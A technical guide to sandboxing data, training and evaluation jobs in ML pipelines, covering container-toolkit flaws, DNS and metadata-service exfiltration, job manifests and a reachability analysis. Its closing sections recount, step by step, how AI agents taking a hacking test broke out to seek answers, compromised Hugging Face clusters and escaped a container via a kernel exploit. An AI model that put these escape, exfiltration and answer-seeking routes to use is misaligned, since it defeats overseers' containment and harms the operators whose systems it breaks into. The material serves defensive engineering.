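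Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a software bug. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* covers GPUThor, an attack that University of Toronto researchers used to gain full control of the host from an unprivileged GPU program. It worked despite error-correcting memory, which NVIDIA had recommended as the defence. The report names four workstation cards from one older generation and no data-centre cards. The attack is also easy to notice. On one card with error correction on, it forced a reset about every two hours, and within a day the card flagged itself for replacement.

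### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A GPU container needs the driver's files and devices before it starts, and on most systems the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and processes container images that an attacker may have built. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in it.

| Flaw | Cause | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in toolkit version |
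|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A gap between checking something and using it, during which it could change | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (September 2024), incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same kind of gap, which the earlier fix had left open | 8.3 | 1.17.4 (February 2025) |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged helper started with unrestricted environment variables | 9.0 | 1.17.8 (July 2025) |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between check and use | 8.5 | 1.19.1 (2026) |

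The security company Wiz discovered the 2024 flaw and estimated that it affected over 35% of cloud environments. Anyone who controlled a container image could use the flaw to gain full access to the host that ran it, even if the host was not reachable from the internet, because the victim would fetch the image. Trend Micro examined NVIDIA's patch in October 2024 and found it incomplete. TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* reported the resulting second flaw. Teams that updated promptly in September therefore remained exposed for months.

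CVE-2025-23266 came from the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) traces it to hooks, helper programs that the toolkit runs while preparing a container. The toolkit didn't restrict environment variables before it started a hook, so an attacker could run code on the host. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions as 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters.

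INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates the flaw critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it important, mainly because of what an attacker needs beforehand. Those prerequisites offer little protection against a supply-chain attacker who already controls an image.

The 2024 flaw did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface, a standard in which a file declares the devices and driver files that a container receives. CVE-2025-23266 did not affect recent toolkit versions in that mode either. This is some evidence for declaring device access in advance, although both flaws were in particular code and the next one may be elsewhere. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives 1 July as the latest flaw's publication date, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no alternative to installing the update.

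Attackers exploit these flaws while the toolkit is setting up the container, so tighter limits on the job come too late. Pinning the image by its hash helps only if the image was harmless when the team pinned it. gVisor may not help either, because a team can run it underneath NVIDIA's container software, and the toolkit then still prepares the container. Running the toolkit and the container inside the same virtual machine does help, because the attacker then takes over only that virtual machine.

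### Blocking the network and name lookups

A job with no network connection has very little to attack or misuse. gVisor's developers found networking difficult to add, partly because it could significantly weaken the sandbox's security (gVisor, 2020). Jobs that need a network service should have *default-deny* egress, in which a firewall blocks every destination except those in the manifest. The firewall has to run outside the job, where hostile code can't change its rules.

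NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents, works on this principle and enforces a declared policy file. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) claims that attaching a GPU does not relax any security controls. The policy file may well stay the same, but attaching a GPU adds its driver to the code that the job can attack. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA also fixed two serious bugs in OpenShell in August 2026. One was a sandbox escape rated 9.9, and the other was a way around the network rules.

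Teams often forget that a job can leak data through name lookups. Before a program connects to a named server, it sends the name to a resolver, which finds the address. If the resolver doesn't recognise the name, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore have the job look up names that contain stolen data, and read the data from the queries that arrive. A firewall that blocks direct connections but allows lookups won't stop this, because the job never connects to the attacker directly.

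A DNS name can hold about 150 bytes of encoded data, which is enough for most access keys. At 100 lookups a second, the parser could send out about 160 MB during the enrich job's three hours. That is a small fraction of a day's several gigabytes of documents, but enough to hold every secret the parser can find. A job without network access should therefore have no resolver. For other jobs, the resolver should answer only for names in the manifest and forward nothing else.

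Address rules also have a weakness because many unrelated websites can share one address at a large hosting company. A proxy that checks the requested name is more precise, but data can still reach an attacker who has an account on a correctly identified service.

### The metadata service

On the large cloud platforms, each virtual machine can look up facts about itself from a *metadata service*, usually at the address 169.254.169.254. If the operator has given the machine an identity in the cloud account, the service also provides temporary credentials for that identity, which any program on the machine can normally obtain with a simple web request. A job that starts with no secrets in its files or environment variables can therefore still get a working cloud credential.

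A firewall at the edge of the team's network can't stop a job from reaching the metadata service, because the request never reaches the firewall. The block has to be on the machine itself, between the job and the service. The newer version of AWS's metadata service requires the caller to fetch a session token first. This stops some attacks that trick a web server into forwarding a request, but code inside the job can still fetch the token. AWS also lets operators limit how many network hops a reply may travel. A limit of one keeps replies from reaching many containers, but not those that use the host's network directly.

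Operators should also give the machine's own identity as few permissions as possible, because an attacker who escapes from a container to the host gets past the block and can request that identity's credential.

### Credentials for one job

The enrich job needs no storage credential because trusted programs stage its inputs and collect its output. Some jobs can't work this way. For example, a training job that runs for weeks has to save checkpoints as it goes, and it may read more data than fits on its machines.

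A job can use a short-lived credential tied to its manifest. When the job starts, the scheduler signs a token that identifies it. The cloud's credential service verifies the signature and exchanges the token for a storage credential, which might last an hour and allow the job to read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder. A trusted process outside the sandbox renews the credential until the job ends. If the job can't delete or overwrite earlier checkpoints, neither can an attacker who takes control of it partway through.

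Expiry alone does little to limit what hostile code can steal while a job is running. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a thief can copy it in under two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A credential that opens the whole store for 15 minutes leaves time to steal several such models. Short lifetimes mainly help with credentials that an attacker finds later, for example in an old log. Limiting theft during the job requires a credential that covers fewer files.

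Suppose an engineer moves the enrich job into a Firecracker virtual machine but keeps the team's storage key in an environment variable and allows connections to the storage service. The parser can then list the store, download checkpoints into the job and overwrite files that the train job will load. It can do this without escaping the virtual machine, because the storage service carries out these requests for anyone with the key. The table compares this arrangement with two others.

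| Where the enrich job runs | Storage access | What a hostile parser can reach without an exploit | What a Linux kernel exploit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | None; files staged | One day's documents and the classifier | The host, its other jobs and its credentials |
| Firecracker | Team-wide key | Every dataset and checkpoint | Control of the guest, which hardly matters by then |
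| Firecracker | None; files staged | One day's documents and the classifier | Control of the guest |

A team that runs everything in containers with one shared key should usually replace the key first. Any malicious package can use a key it finds in its environment, but only some attackers have a working kernel exploit.

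## Manifests for data, training and evaluation jobs

The enrich job is easy to declare because its inputs exist before it starts, it writes one file and it needs no network. Other jobs are harder to declare. A crawler's downloads can't be listed in advance, a training run writes files for weeks and restarts after failures, and an evaluation runs code that a model writes during the run. For these jobs, an engineer has to split the work into parts with different permissions or replace a fixed list with a narrow rule.

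### Crawling with a fetcher and a parser

If the ingest job crawls the web itself instead of downloading a published crawl, nobody knows the hashes of the pages in advance, and any page may link to an unfamiliar site. The manifest therefore has to allow the whole public internet. If the same job also extracts the text, a malicious parser can send out anything it can read.

The remedy is to make two jobs of it. A *fetcher* downloads pages and stores them without interpreting them, and a *parser* extracts the text with no network. In the same illustrative format as before, the two manifests might be:

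```yaml
job: fetch
image: fetcher@sha256:93d0…
inputs:
  - name: url-list-2026-10-05
    sha256: c2f8…
output:
  path: /out/pages
  max_size: 200 GB
network: public internet only
credentials: none
---
job: parse
image: text-parser@sha256:0b6e…
inputs:
  - name: pages-2026-10-05   # hash recorded after fetch
outputs:
  - path: /out/documents
    max_size: 20 GB
  - path: /out/links.txt
    max_size: 100 MB
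network: none
```

An attacker who takes over the fetcher gets a list of web addresses and some public pages. They can also alter pages and use the connection to attack other people's websites, so the fetcher still needs a traffic limit. A "public internet only" rule must exclude the team's own network and the cloud metadata service. A firewall should enforce the rule, because a public page can redirect the fetcher to an internal address after it has checked the original address.

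Crawlers discover new pages by parsing fetched pages for links, so the fetching and parsing jobs take turns, with the parser's list of links becoming the fetcher's next input. A hostile parser can use that list to send data out by writing stolen text into web addresses on the attacker's server, which the fetcher will then request. This hardly matters while the parser handles only public pages. Licensed or private documents should go to a separate parsing job whose links are never fetched.

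Some sources need their own fetchers. A commercial data feed usually requires a password, so its fetcher holds only that password and can contact only that supplier. Pages that assemble their text with JavaScript need a fetcher with a browser. Because the browser runs the site's code while the network is on, this fetcher should run in a virtual machine that the team discards after each batch.

Splitting a program this way need not slow it down much. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for code written by AI agents, in which each stage of a pipeline can have its own permissions. One stage might have access to private data, another to the network and a third to untrusted content. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start time on a workstation. At that rate, starting a new parser for each of a million documents would add about 83 minutes of processor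 time, while starting one for every thousand documents would add five seconds. A document that exploits a bug in the parser could then corrupt only its own batch. But Sandlock relies on the host's kernel to enforce its rules, so a kernel bug like Copy Fail could defeat it.

### Brokers for hosted models and labelling firms

The enrich job becomes harder to confine if it sends documents to a hosted model for labelling. Even if the job can reach only that service's address, the malicious parser could send documents to an attacker's account there.

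A broker removes the choice of account, and most other choices too. It runs outside the sandbox and handles each request as follows:

1. The job sends the broker a document's identifier. It doesn't send the text.
2. The broker finds that document among the job's declared inputs and puts it into a request that reviewers approved. The request fixes the model's name and leaves web access and other tools off.
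3. The broker adds the team's key and sends the request to one fixed address.
4. It checks that the reply is a score between 0 and 1 and a known topic code, and returns only those two values.

The broker also counts requests. If the manifest allows one request per document, a hostile parser can't run up a large bill or use the service as a free chatbot.

Step 1 provides much of the protection because the job supplies identifiers instead of text. If the job could supply its own text, it could send anything it can read. That text would arrive in the team's account, where an outside attacker normally can't see it, but a hosted model with web access could pass it on. With identifiers, the job can influence only which documents the broker sends and in what order. The provider still receives the documents, so the broker doesn't protect against a provider that is dishonest or returns wrong labels.

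Many tasks need a looser format than this. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (2026) describes MedicalMLOmni, a system that writes and runs training code for medical images. The code runs with the dataset read-only and outbound networking off. A separate channel searches published research. It carries only a task description typed by the user and summary statistics, such as the type of scan and the number of images in each class. The images, filenames and patient identifiers stay on the local machine. The free-text description is the weak point, and the designers make the user responsible for what it contains. They also offer a local copy of the research papers, which removes the outbound channel but goes out of date. Similarly, a team that labels documents can download an open-weight model and run it inside the enrich job, which uses GPU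 time but restores `network: none`.

Human labellers take days, and no job should hold a connection open that long, so a team can split the work into two jobs. The first prepares a batch file, which a trusted process uploads to the labelling firm. The second reads the returned labels offline. Because the returned file comes from outside, the second job should treat it as untrusted, like a downloaded web page.

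### Dataset loaders and configuration files are code

Many of the datasets and configuration files used by AI components can run code. Engineers tend to accept such files with little review while checking the program's own code carefully, which is a mistake for these components.

Some datasets come with a loader, a Python script that downloads the files and arranges them into rows. A program that opens such a dataset also runs the script. Hugging Face once had to switch off its online preview for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it, as a member of its forum explained in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Version 4.0.0 of its Datasets library dropped support for loader scripts, which broke datasets that relied on them, including GAIA, a test for AI assistants. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc asked for a version without a script, and the maintainer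 replied that they had no time to make one.

In July 2026, attackers got into Hugging Face's own systems through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset ran code on a processing machine through both a dataset loader and a template injection in a configuration file. In the template injection, the software filled in a text template and executed part of what the attacker had written there.

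A model's configuration file can also let an attacker run code. The security company Palo Alto Networks found the same flaw in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three used Hydra, a tool that builds Python objects from a settings file. The file names a class and its arguments, but Hydra accepts any function in place of the class, so an attacker can name Python's `exec` function and supply a program as the argument. Two of the libraries stored their weights only in safetensors, a format designed to keep code out of model files, but an attacker could still run a program through the settings file. Palo Alto Networks had seen no real attacks of this kind by December 2025.

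The repairs illustrate why listing what is permitted works better than listing what is forbidden. Hydra's developers wrote a list of dangerous functions to block, but an attacker can evade it by reaching the same function under another name, such as `enum.bltns.eval`. NVIDIA's repair to its NeMo library permits only names from a short list of packages, then imports the object and checks where it really came from, because a permitted name can lead to a forbidden function.

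*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counted around 45,000 model repositories on five platforms that execute arbitrary code when loaded. Most of these repositories are presumably not malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the protections that frameworks and model-sharing sites offer, found new vulnerabilities even in those promoted as secure, and concluded that users should treat shared models as code.

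Loaders and settings files listed in a manifest need a pinned hash and a reviewer who reads them as programs. Running each loader only once is better still. The fetcher downloads the dataset's files, then a conversion job with no network access runs the loader and writes plain Parquet. Every later job reads only the Parquet. This would also make a dataset like GAIA usable again for a team that has upgraded its library. A hostile loader can still falsify rows during the conversion.

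### Training on a cluster

A large training run spreads over many machines that exchange results at every step, so it can't run without a network. It also has to save checkpoints, report its progress and carry on after a machine breaks. Here is a small manifest for three weeks of training a model with 70 billion parameters:

```yaml
job: train
image: trainer@sha256:d51a…
machines: 64
inputs:
  - name: training-set-2026-10
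    sha256: 8f02…
  - name: run-settings
    sha256: 19bc…
resume_from: latest complete checkpoint of this run
outputs:
  - name: checkpoints
    mode: append only
    max_size: 1 TB each, one every 2 hours
  - name: metrics
    format: 100 named numbers per step
network: machines in this job
credentials: none
time_limit: 21 days
```

The engineer can't list the machines' addresses, because the scheduler picks the machines at the start and replaces any that fail. The manifest therefore treats the whole cluster as one sandbox. Machines may connect only to others in the same job, and the scheduler updates the list of members. AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* recommends a rule like this, which allows connections between members of the same security group. Isolating the machines from each other would add little protection, since all 64 load the same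 image and a malicious package in it would start on every one.

Fast clusters often use network cards that write directly into another machine's memory. This traffic bypasses the host's kernel and therefore its firewall, so the cards or the switches have to enforce the membership rule.

SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for building models, already offers much of this design under the name network isolation. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) explains that an isolated container can't make outbound calls to any service, including Amazon's own storage, and receives no AWS credentials. Machines in a distributed job can reach only one another. SageMaker downloads the training data and uploads the results outside the container. AWS describes a threat much like the one this design addresses, in which malicious code in a public library copies data to a remote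 host.

Network isolation is off by default in SageMaker, and the ready-made container for reinforcement learning doesn't support it because it needs direct access to storage. AWS requires isolation for models and training algorithms from its marketplace, which contain third-party code. Trend Micro's instructions for turning on isolation show that a SageMaker job definition also names its input channels, its output location and, optionally, a place for checkpoints. With isolation on, the definition comes close to a declared manifest. The main difference is that it lists storage locations instead of hashes, so anyone who can write to an input folder can change what the job reads.

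#### Checkpoints and restarts

A training job doesn't need even a short-lived storage credential if a trusted process on each machine handles the transfers. The job writes its share of a checkpoint to local disk. The trusted process computes a hash, uploads the share under a new name and refuses any name that already exists. When all 64 shares have arrived, it writes an index of their hashes, and the checkpoint counts as complete only after that. If a machine fails partway through, the restarted job ignores the incomplete checkpoint.

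Checkpoints fill append-only storage quickly. This model's weights take 140 GB, but a checkpoint for resuming training also contains the optimizer's running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes 980 GB. Saving one every two hours for 21 days produces 252 checkpoints, or about 247 TB. The team will want to delete most of them. A separate clean-up job should do this under a fixed rule, such as keeping one checkpoint a day, and the training job should not be able to influence which checkpoints are kept.

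A restarted job reads a checkpoint that didn't exist when the reviewer approved the manifest, so the manifest couldn't include its hash. The `resume_from` line gives a rule instead, and the resolver fills in the hash from the index. The checkpoint should be in a format that can't contain executable code, because a compromised run could write a pickle file that runs malicious code in the trusted process or evaluate job that opens it.

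Restarting a job does not undo an attack, because the same image reloads the malicious package and the checkpoint preserves whatever the package did to the weights. If the team learns that a bad package entered with an image update on day 12, it can resume from the day 11 checkpoint under a corrected manifest. Because the checkpoint history is append-only, the team can be confident that the package did not rewrite that earlier checkpoint.

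#### Metrics that travel one way

Many teams watch their runs on a hosted experiment tracker, which normally requires giving the job a key and an internet connection. It is safer for the job to write its metrics to a local file and for a trusted process to forward them to the tracker. That process passes nothing back to the job, so an attacker who controls the tracker can't send instructions to code inside it. AWS's *How does my SageMaker container access Amazon S3 data* describes a similar arrangement, in which internal processes on each machine pass logs and metrics to Amazon's monitoring service, and the container has neither a connection to that service nor credentials for it.

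Hostile code can still send out stolen data over a one-way connection. If a job reports 100 four-byte numbers per step and takes a step every 10 seconds, the code could hide about 73 MB in the metrics over three weeks. That is enough for keys or excerpts from the training data, but only about 0.05% of the weights. Free-text logs can carry far more, so they should stay in the team's own storage, and only the declared numbers should go to an outside tracker.

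### Evaluation: separating the model, the grader and the answers

In many evaluations, the model writes programs and runs commands that no reviewer can read beforehand. The model under test is therefore an untrusted component, even though the team made it. A model rewarded during training for high scores may also look for the answers instead of solving the task, and a simple file search could find them if they are on the same disk as the model's code.

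Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates, and the evaluation judges it with hidden tests. The evaluate job then needs five manifests:

| Part | May read | May write | May contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | The checkpoint | The model's replies | The harness |
| Harness | The task instructions | A log of the run | The model server and the workspace |
| Workspace | Task files and a fixed set of packages | One submission | Nothing |
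| Grader | The submission and the test inputs | The submission's outputs | Nothing |
| Answer check | Those outputs and the secret answers | One score per task | Nothing |

The harness, the program that conducts the test, passes the instructions to the model and runs the model's commands in the workspace. When the model finishes, a collector takes the submitted function, and the sandbox software then destroys the workspace. The grader starts in a fresh sandbox and runs the function on lists of dates. A separate program compares the results with the correct answers.

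The arrangement above separates the grader from the answers because test suites commonly run a submission and its tests in one Python process, where code can read the expected results or replace the function that compares them. With the separation, the submission receives the test inputs only after the model has finished and never has access to the answers, though an incorrect submission may still pass a weak test.

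*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a design with part of this separation. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. Teams can separately limit the model's tools, its access to the host and its access to the network. For isolation from the host, the options range from Docker containers to full virtual machines. UK AISI says that US government testers and the research groups METR and Apollo Research have also adopted the sandbox software.

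Inspect's sandbox confines the model's commands but not the evaluation program. According to Inspect's manual, the code of tools, agents and scorers runs outside the container except where it explicitly executes work inside. A malicious package that a scorer imports can therefore read the answers and use the keys for the model service, even with the container's network turned off. To defend against bad packages as well as bad models, a team should run Inspect itself under a manifest, with a broker for the model service. The manual also describes named environments, which let a custom scorer run a submission in a different container from the model's workspace.

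According to the manual, the Docker configuration that Inspect generates has no network access, but a custom configuration replaces it completely. An engineer who writes one just to raise the memory limit gets Docker's default, which includes internet access, unless they repeat the line `network_mode: none`. Inspect also blocks containers from writing to folders on the host. Without this block, an agent could edit the configuration file and give later tests more privileges.

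Models often try to install packages, and nobody can predict which ones. The simplest solution is an image with a few hundred common packages preinstalled. A read-only snapshot of a package registry offers more choice, but hostile code can attack the shared cache that serves it.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, blocking these jobs' direct internet access was not enough because they could still reach shared services that had it. OpenAI says it now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster. These jobs may use only a cached internet service, and only when a specific workflow needs it. The company is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that the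 jobs can still contact. This account is OpenAI's own, and some of the work was unfinished when the company published it.

### One manifest per pipeline, job or library

Using one manifest for the whole pipeline takes the least effort. The manifest would have to permit everything that any job needs, including open internet access for the fetcher, checkpoints for training and secret answers for grading, so a malicious text parser would have access to all of it. This still provides some protection by isolating the pipeline from the rest of the company, but it does not contain an attack within the pipeline.

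Giving each job its own manifest removes most of that access. With the splits described above, the six jobs become eleven: two for ingest, five for evaluate and one for each of the others. Each manifest needs an owner who updates it when the code changes. Daily jobs can run from one approved template. The splits create extra files, but writing and rereading 200 GB of web pages takes only minutes on fast storage.

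Limits have to apply to each job as well as to the tool that starts it. SageMaker Studio, Amazon's browser-based workbench, can keep an engineer's notebook inside a private network. AWS's *Network management* notes that training jobs launched from the notebook don't inherit this setting. The engineer has to set it for each job, or the job will have internet access.

Manifests for each library give the tightest control but take the most work, because a pipeline may contain thousands of packages and an update can change what any of them needs. NeMo's check on configuration files is a library limit that takes less work because it controls only one dangerous operation. However, it runs in the same process as the code it protects, so malicious code that is already running can switch it off. Moving a risky library into its own process, as Wang and Zheng's sandbox allows, gives much of the protection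 of per-library manifests without a policy for every package.

Google and OpenAI have published plans that do not include a manifest for each job. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) sets out Google's advice on AI supply chains, which is to record where each model and dataset came from and to sign the records. This advice covers only provenance and does not restrict jobs. OpenAI's plan restricts jobs by class, with one set of rules for high-risk jobs and another for other research jobs. A few classes are much easier to maintain than hundreds of manifests, but a job may be able to reach data that only another job in its class needs.

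Chuvakin also warns that security measures rarely work when developers won't or can't use them, which is a good reason not to split every job. A job is worth splitting when one part handles untrusted material and another part needs access that the first does not. The fetcher and parser should be separate for this reason, as should the workspace and the answers. The filter job should stay whole because dropping low-scoring documents and removing duplicates both require the same documents and no network access, so a hostile package could reach almost as much under two manifests as under one.

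## How far a compromised job can spread

Before splitting a job or taking away a credential, an engineer should work out how much the change would reduce what an attacker could reach from the job. One method is to draw the pipeline as a graph whose nodes are jobs, stores (folders or databases that each hold one kind of data), credentials and services. An edge runs from one node to another if control of the first lets an attacker read or alter the second.

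To compute a job's reach, the engineer starts at that job and follows the edges until they lead to nothing new. The route onward depends on what the attacker can do at each node:

- A store that the attacker can only read is a dead end, unless it contains a credential.
- A store that the attacker can alter leads to every job that reads it.
- A credential leads to everything it opens.
- A service leads to everything it can open itself, if the attacker can take it over or trick it into making requests.

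GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), written after agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment through a package cache, points out that if a job can take over a service it connects to, it can also reach whatever that service can reach. Engineers can easily overlook a service's outgoing connections because they tend to judge a permitted connection by what data could leak through it.

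A job that reads altered data usually still runs its own program, so the attacker doesn't necessarily control it. The search therefore produces two results. *Access* is what code in the compromised job can read, write or use. *Influence* is the set of other jobs that use data the compromised job has affected.

### Six jobs, twelve stores and five credentials

In this invented version of the six-job pipeline, evaluation is a single job to keep the graph small.

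| Job | Stores it needs to read | Store it needs to write |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Source list | Raw documents |
| Enrich | Raw documents, pretrained models | Labels |
| Filter | Raw documents, labels, blocklists | Training sets |
| Train | Training sets, pretrained models, run settings, checkpoints | Checkpoints |
| Evaluate | Checkpoints, benchmark tasks, benchmark answers | Scores |
| Report | Scores | Reports |

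The team has five credentials: a storage key that opens all twelve stores, a cluster token that can submit jobs, and one key each for the labelling service, the experiment tracker and the code repository.

Suppose the enrich job's text parser is malicious, and the job starts with the storage key and the cluster token in its environment. The search goes as follows:

1. The storage key lets the parser read and write all twelve stores.
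2. The run settings, which are in one of those stores, contain the labelling and tracker keys in plain text.
3. The cluster token lets the parser submit a job under the report job's account, which comes with the code-repository key.

The parser began with two ambient credentials and ended with all five. An audit of the job's environment variables would have found only the original two.

| What the parser can do | With ambient credentials | Under the manifest |
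|---|---|---|
| Stores it can read | 12 | 2 |
| Stores it can write | 12 | 1 |
| Credentials it can use | 5 | 0 |
| Other jobs it can influence | 5 | 4 |

The compromised enrich job's access falls from 29 permissions to 3, but its influence hardly changes. The filter job reads the false labels, the train job learns from the documents that filter kept, the evaluate job tests the resulting checkpoint, and the report job summarises the scores. Five of the twelve stores end up with data that the parser has shaped. Ingest is unaffected because it doesn't read anything that enrich or the later jobs write. If the team later uses its new model as the quality classifier, the parser's influence would also return to enrich and remain after the bad parser was removed.

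The manifest makes theft and direct spread much harder, but the team can't stop the filter from using the enrich job's labels, because supplying those labels is why the team runs the job.

An influence edge can also turn into an access edge. If the filter job's Parquet reader has a bug, a malformed label file might let the attacker run code in that job. Under filter's manifest, the attacker could then read four stores in total and write to two, still without any credentials. Taking over the train job would require another bug. Without manifests, the attacker would find the shared storage key in filter as well.

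The graph also helps the team decide what to fix first. In this example, removing only the storage key from enrich achieves nothing, because the parser can use the cluster token to submit another job that carries the key. Removing only the cluster token from all the team's jobs cuts the parser off from the code-repository key but not from the twelve stores. To cut off both, the team also has to remove the storage key from enrich.

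A published blocklist and a set of model weights count equally in these totals, so the percentages are of limited use. It is often more useful to pick one store and check which jobs can access it. For example, all six jobs can read the checkpoints with the shared key, but only train and evaluate can under manifests.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion is a good real-world test of the model. It began on the workers that process datasets uploaded by users. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the agents' commands and the company's logs. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers and went from one worker to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in less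 than 13 hours.

The case tests the access half of the model but provides little evidence about influence, because the agents were trying to read things and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

#### From the dataset to the worker

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which describes two ways the attacker got in. One malicious dataset made a worker return the contents of its local files, including its source code and an environment full of secrets and tokens. Another made a worker run the attacker's code.

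The dataset that exposed local files needed no malicious code because it used a documented feature of HDF5, a file format for scientific data, that lets a dataset refer to data stored elsewhere. HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, a statement from the format's maintainers, says that this was not a vulnerability in HDF5. The library has no privileges of its own and read the files with the permissions of the service running it. So even a valid data file can expose whatever else the job can read.

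A manifest would have blocked most of what the attacker obtained through this dataset. The worker would have had only the uploaded dataset, its own program and an environment without secrets, though the attacker would still have been able to read the worker's source code. A manifest would not have stopped the other dataset from running code, and Hugging Face had to close those code paths separately.

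#### From the worker to the outside

OpenAI describes a script the agents then used to control the worker. It checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Setting `network: none` would have kept the script from receiving commands, but a rule that allowed connections only to Hugging Face's own platform would not have.

Swarm traces, a group of investigators working from public evidence, reports in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* that agents used another route out, sending data through DNS requests. If any of those requests came from a worker, its sandbox would have had to block DNS requests too.

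Hugging Face may not be able to run its workers offline. A preview needs only the first rows of a dataset, so copying a very large dataset into the sandbox would be wasteful. A trusted process could fetch only the relevant part, but it might have to interpret the file format to find that part, which would expose the process to hostile files.

#### From the worker to the node

The agents obtained temporary credentials for the node (one machine in the cluster) from the cloud's metadata service. They also obtained more tokens through the worker's access to the cluster. They used those tokens to enter a privileged workload and gain root access to the machine.

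A manifest that gave the worker no network and no token would have blocked this route at the start. The cluster's settings still needed fixing, because other software on it legitimately holds tokens. Anzenna, a security company that analysed the timeline, identifies two weak settings. No rule rejected requests for privileged pods (a pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers), and a storage driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster.

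In OpenAI's account, one agent used a node's credentials to read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster refused the agent's requests for secrets and for wider lists of what was running. Other agents had tokens with broader permissions and got further.

It is unclear whether a worker without tokens would have contained the agents, because they might have looked for a kernel bug instead. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own environment adapted a public exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw and gained root access to the machine running their container. That attack was separate from the one on Hugging Face, but it makes an escape from an ordinary container plausible.

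#### From the node to the clusters

Once an attacker has root access to a node, the manifests of the jobs on it no longer protect anything there. Anzenna reports that the agents found 136 keys in a single cluster secret, a stored object that Kubernetes supplies to software. They included a key for the company's private network and a credential for the service that connected its clusters.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that the agents recovered a signing key and used it to create valid tokens of their own. In the graph, a signing key needs an edge to every identity it can sign for. Replacing the stolen tokens without replacing that key would have accomplished little.

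The agents used the connector credential to cross cluster boundaries. Several clusters shared it, and noze says that a provisioning error had put the credential's account in a group with full administrative rights. OpenAI reports that the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. Anzenna interprets the timeline as showing that they became administrators of two clusters within one second. Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions several internal clusters without saying how much control the agents had in each. The exact extent is unclear, but under all of these accounts the main repair is to give each cluster a separate credential with limited rights.

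A manifest for a dataset worker would not have listed the connector credential, since previewing a dataset doesn't require it. But keeping the credential out of the worker would not have protected it from someone with root access to a node. A team that runs untrusted jobs should keep them on separate machines from software that holds powerful credentials.

#### From the clusters to the source code

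The agents used other stolen credentials to download four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered an automated build. OpenAI says the request was closed without a merge or release.

This route could have led to a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users. The company verified that its container images and published packages were clean, and noze reports that they matched their expected hashes. The hashes helped investigators check for damage afterwards but hadn't kept the agents out of the repository. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to contain test challenges and solutions.

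### The controls that held

Anzenna lists four controls in the timeline that worked. The right-hand column draws on OpenAI and noze as well.

| Control | What it blocked | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Address allow-list in the dataset library | Downloads from outside the platform | Local files and code execution |
| Private link to the main platform's database | Two connection attempts from unlisted origins | The workers' own database, whose password was in their environment |
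| Cloud permissions of the node's identity | Every request to change cloud resources | Reading information about those resources |
| Policy on automated builds | A malicious build script | A build that sent a signal over the network |

The denied cloud requests are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Anzenna notes that the agents marked every destructive request as a dry run, which means the cloud only checks for permission and does not carry out the action. The policy denied permission, but these requests would not have destroyed anything even if it had allowed them.

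The address allow-list resembles a line in a manifest. The agents first tried to make the library download from the metadata service, but the library rejected the address. They then switched to datasets that read local files or ran code, which didn't involve downloading from a web address. The news site Forkast concludes that network defences were irrelevant to the attack.

That is true of how the agents got in but not of what they did next. The allow-list was a check inside the library, so it applied only to the library's own downloads. Once the agents could run their own code, they reached the same metadata service without going through the library. A firewall outside the worker could have blocked both attempts. The link to the main database shows the advantage of enforcing restrictions outside the worker, since the agents' code couldn't bypass one enforced on the database's side of the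 network.

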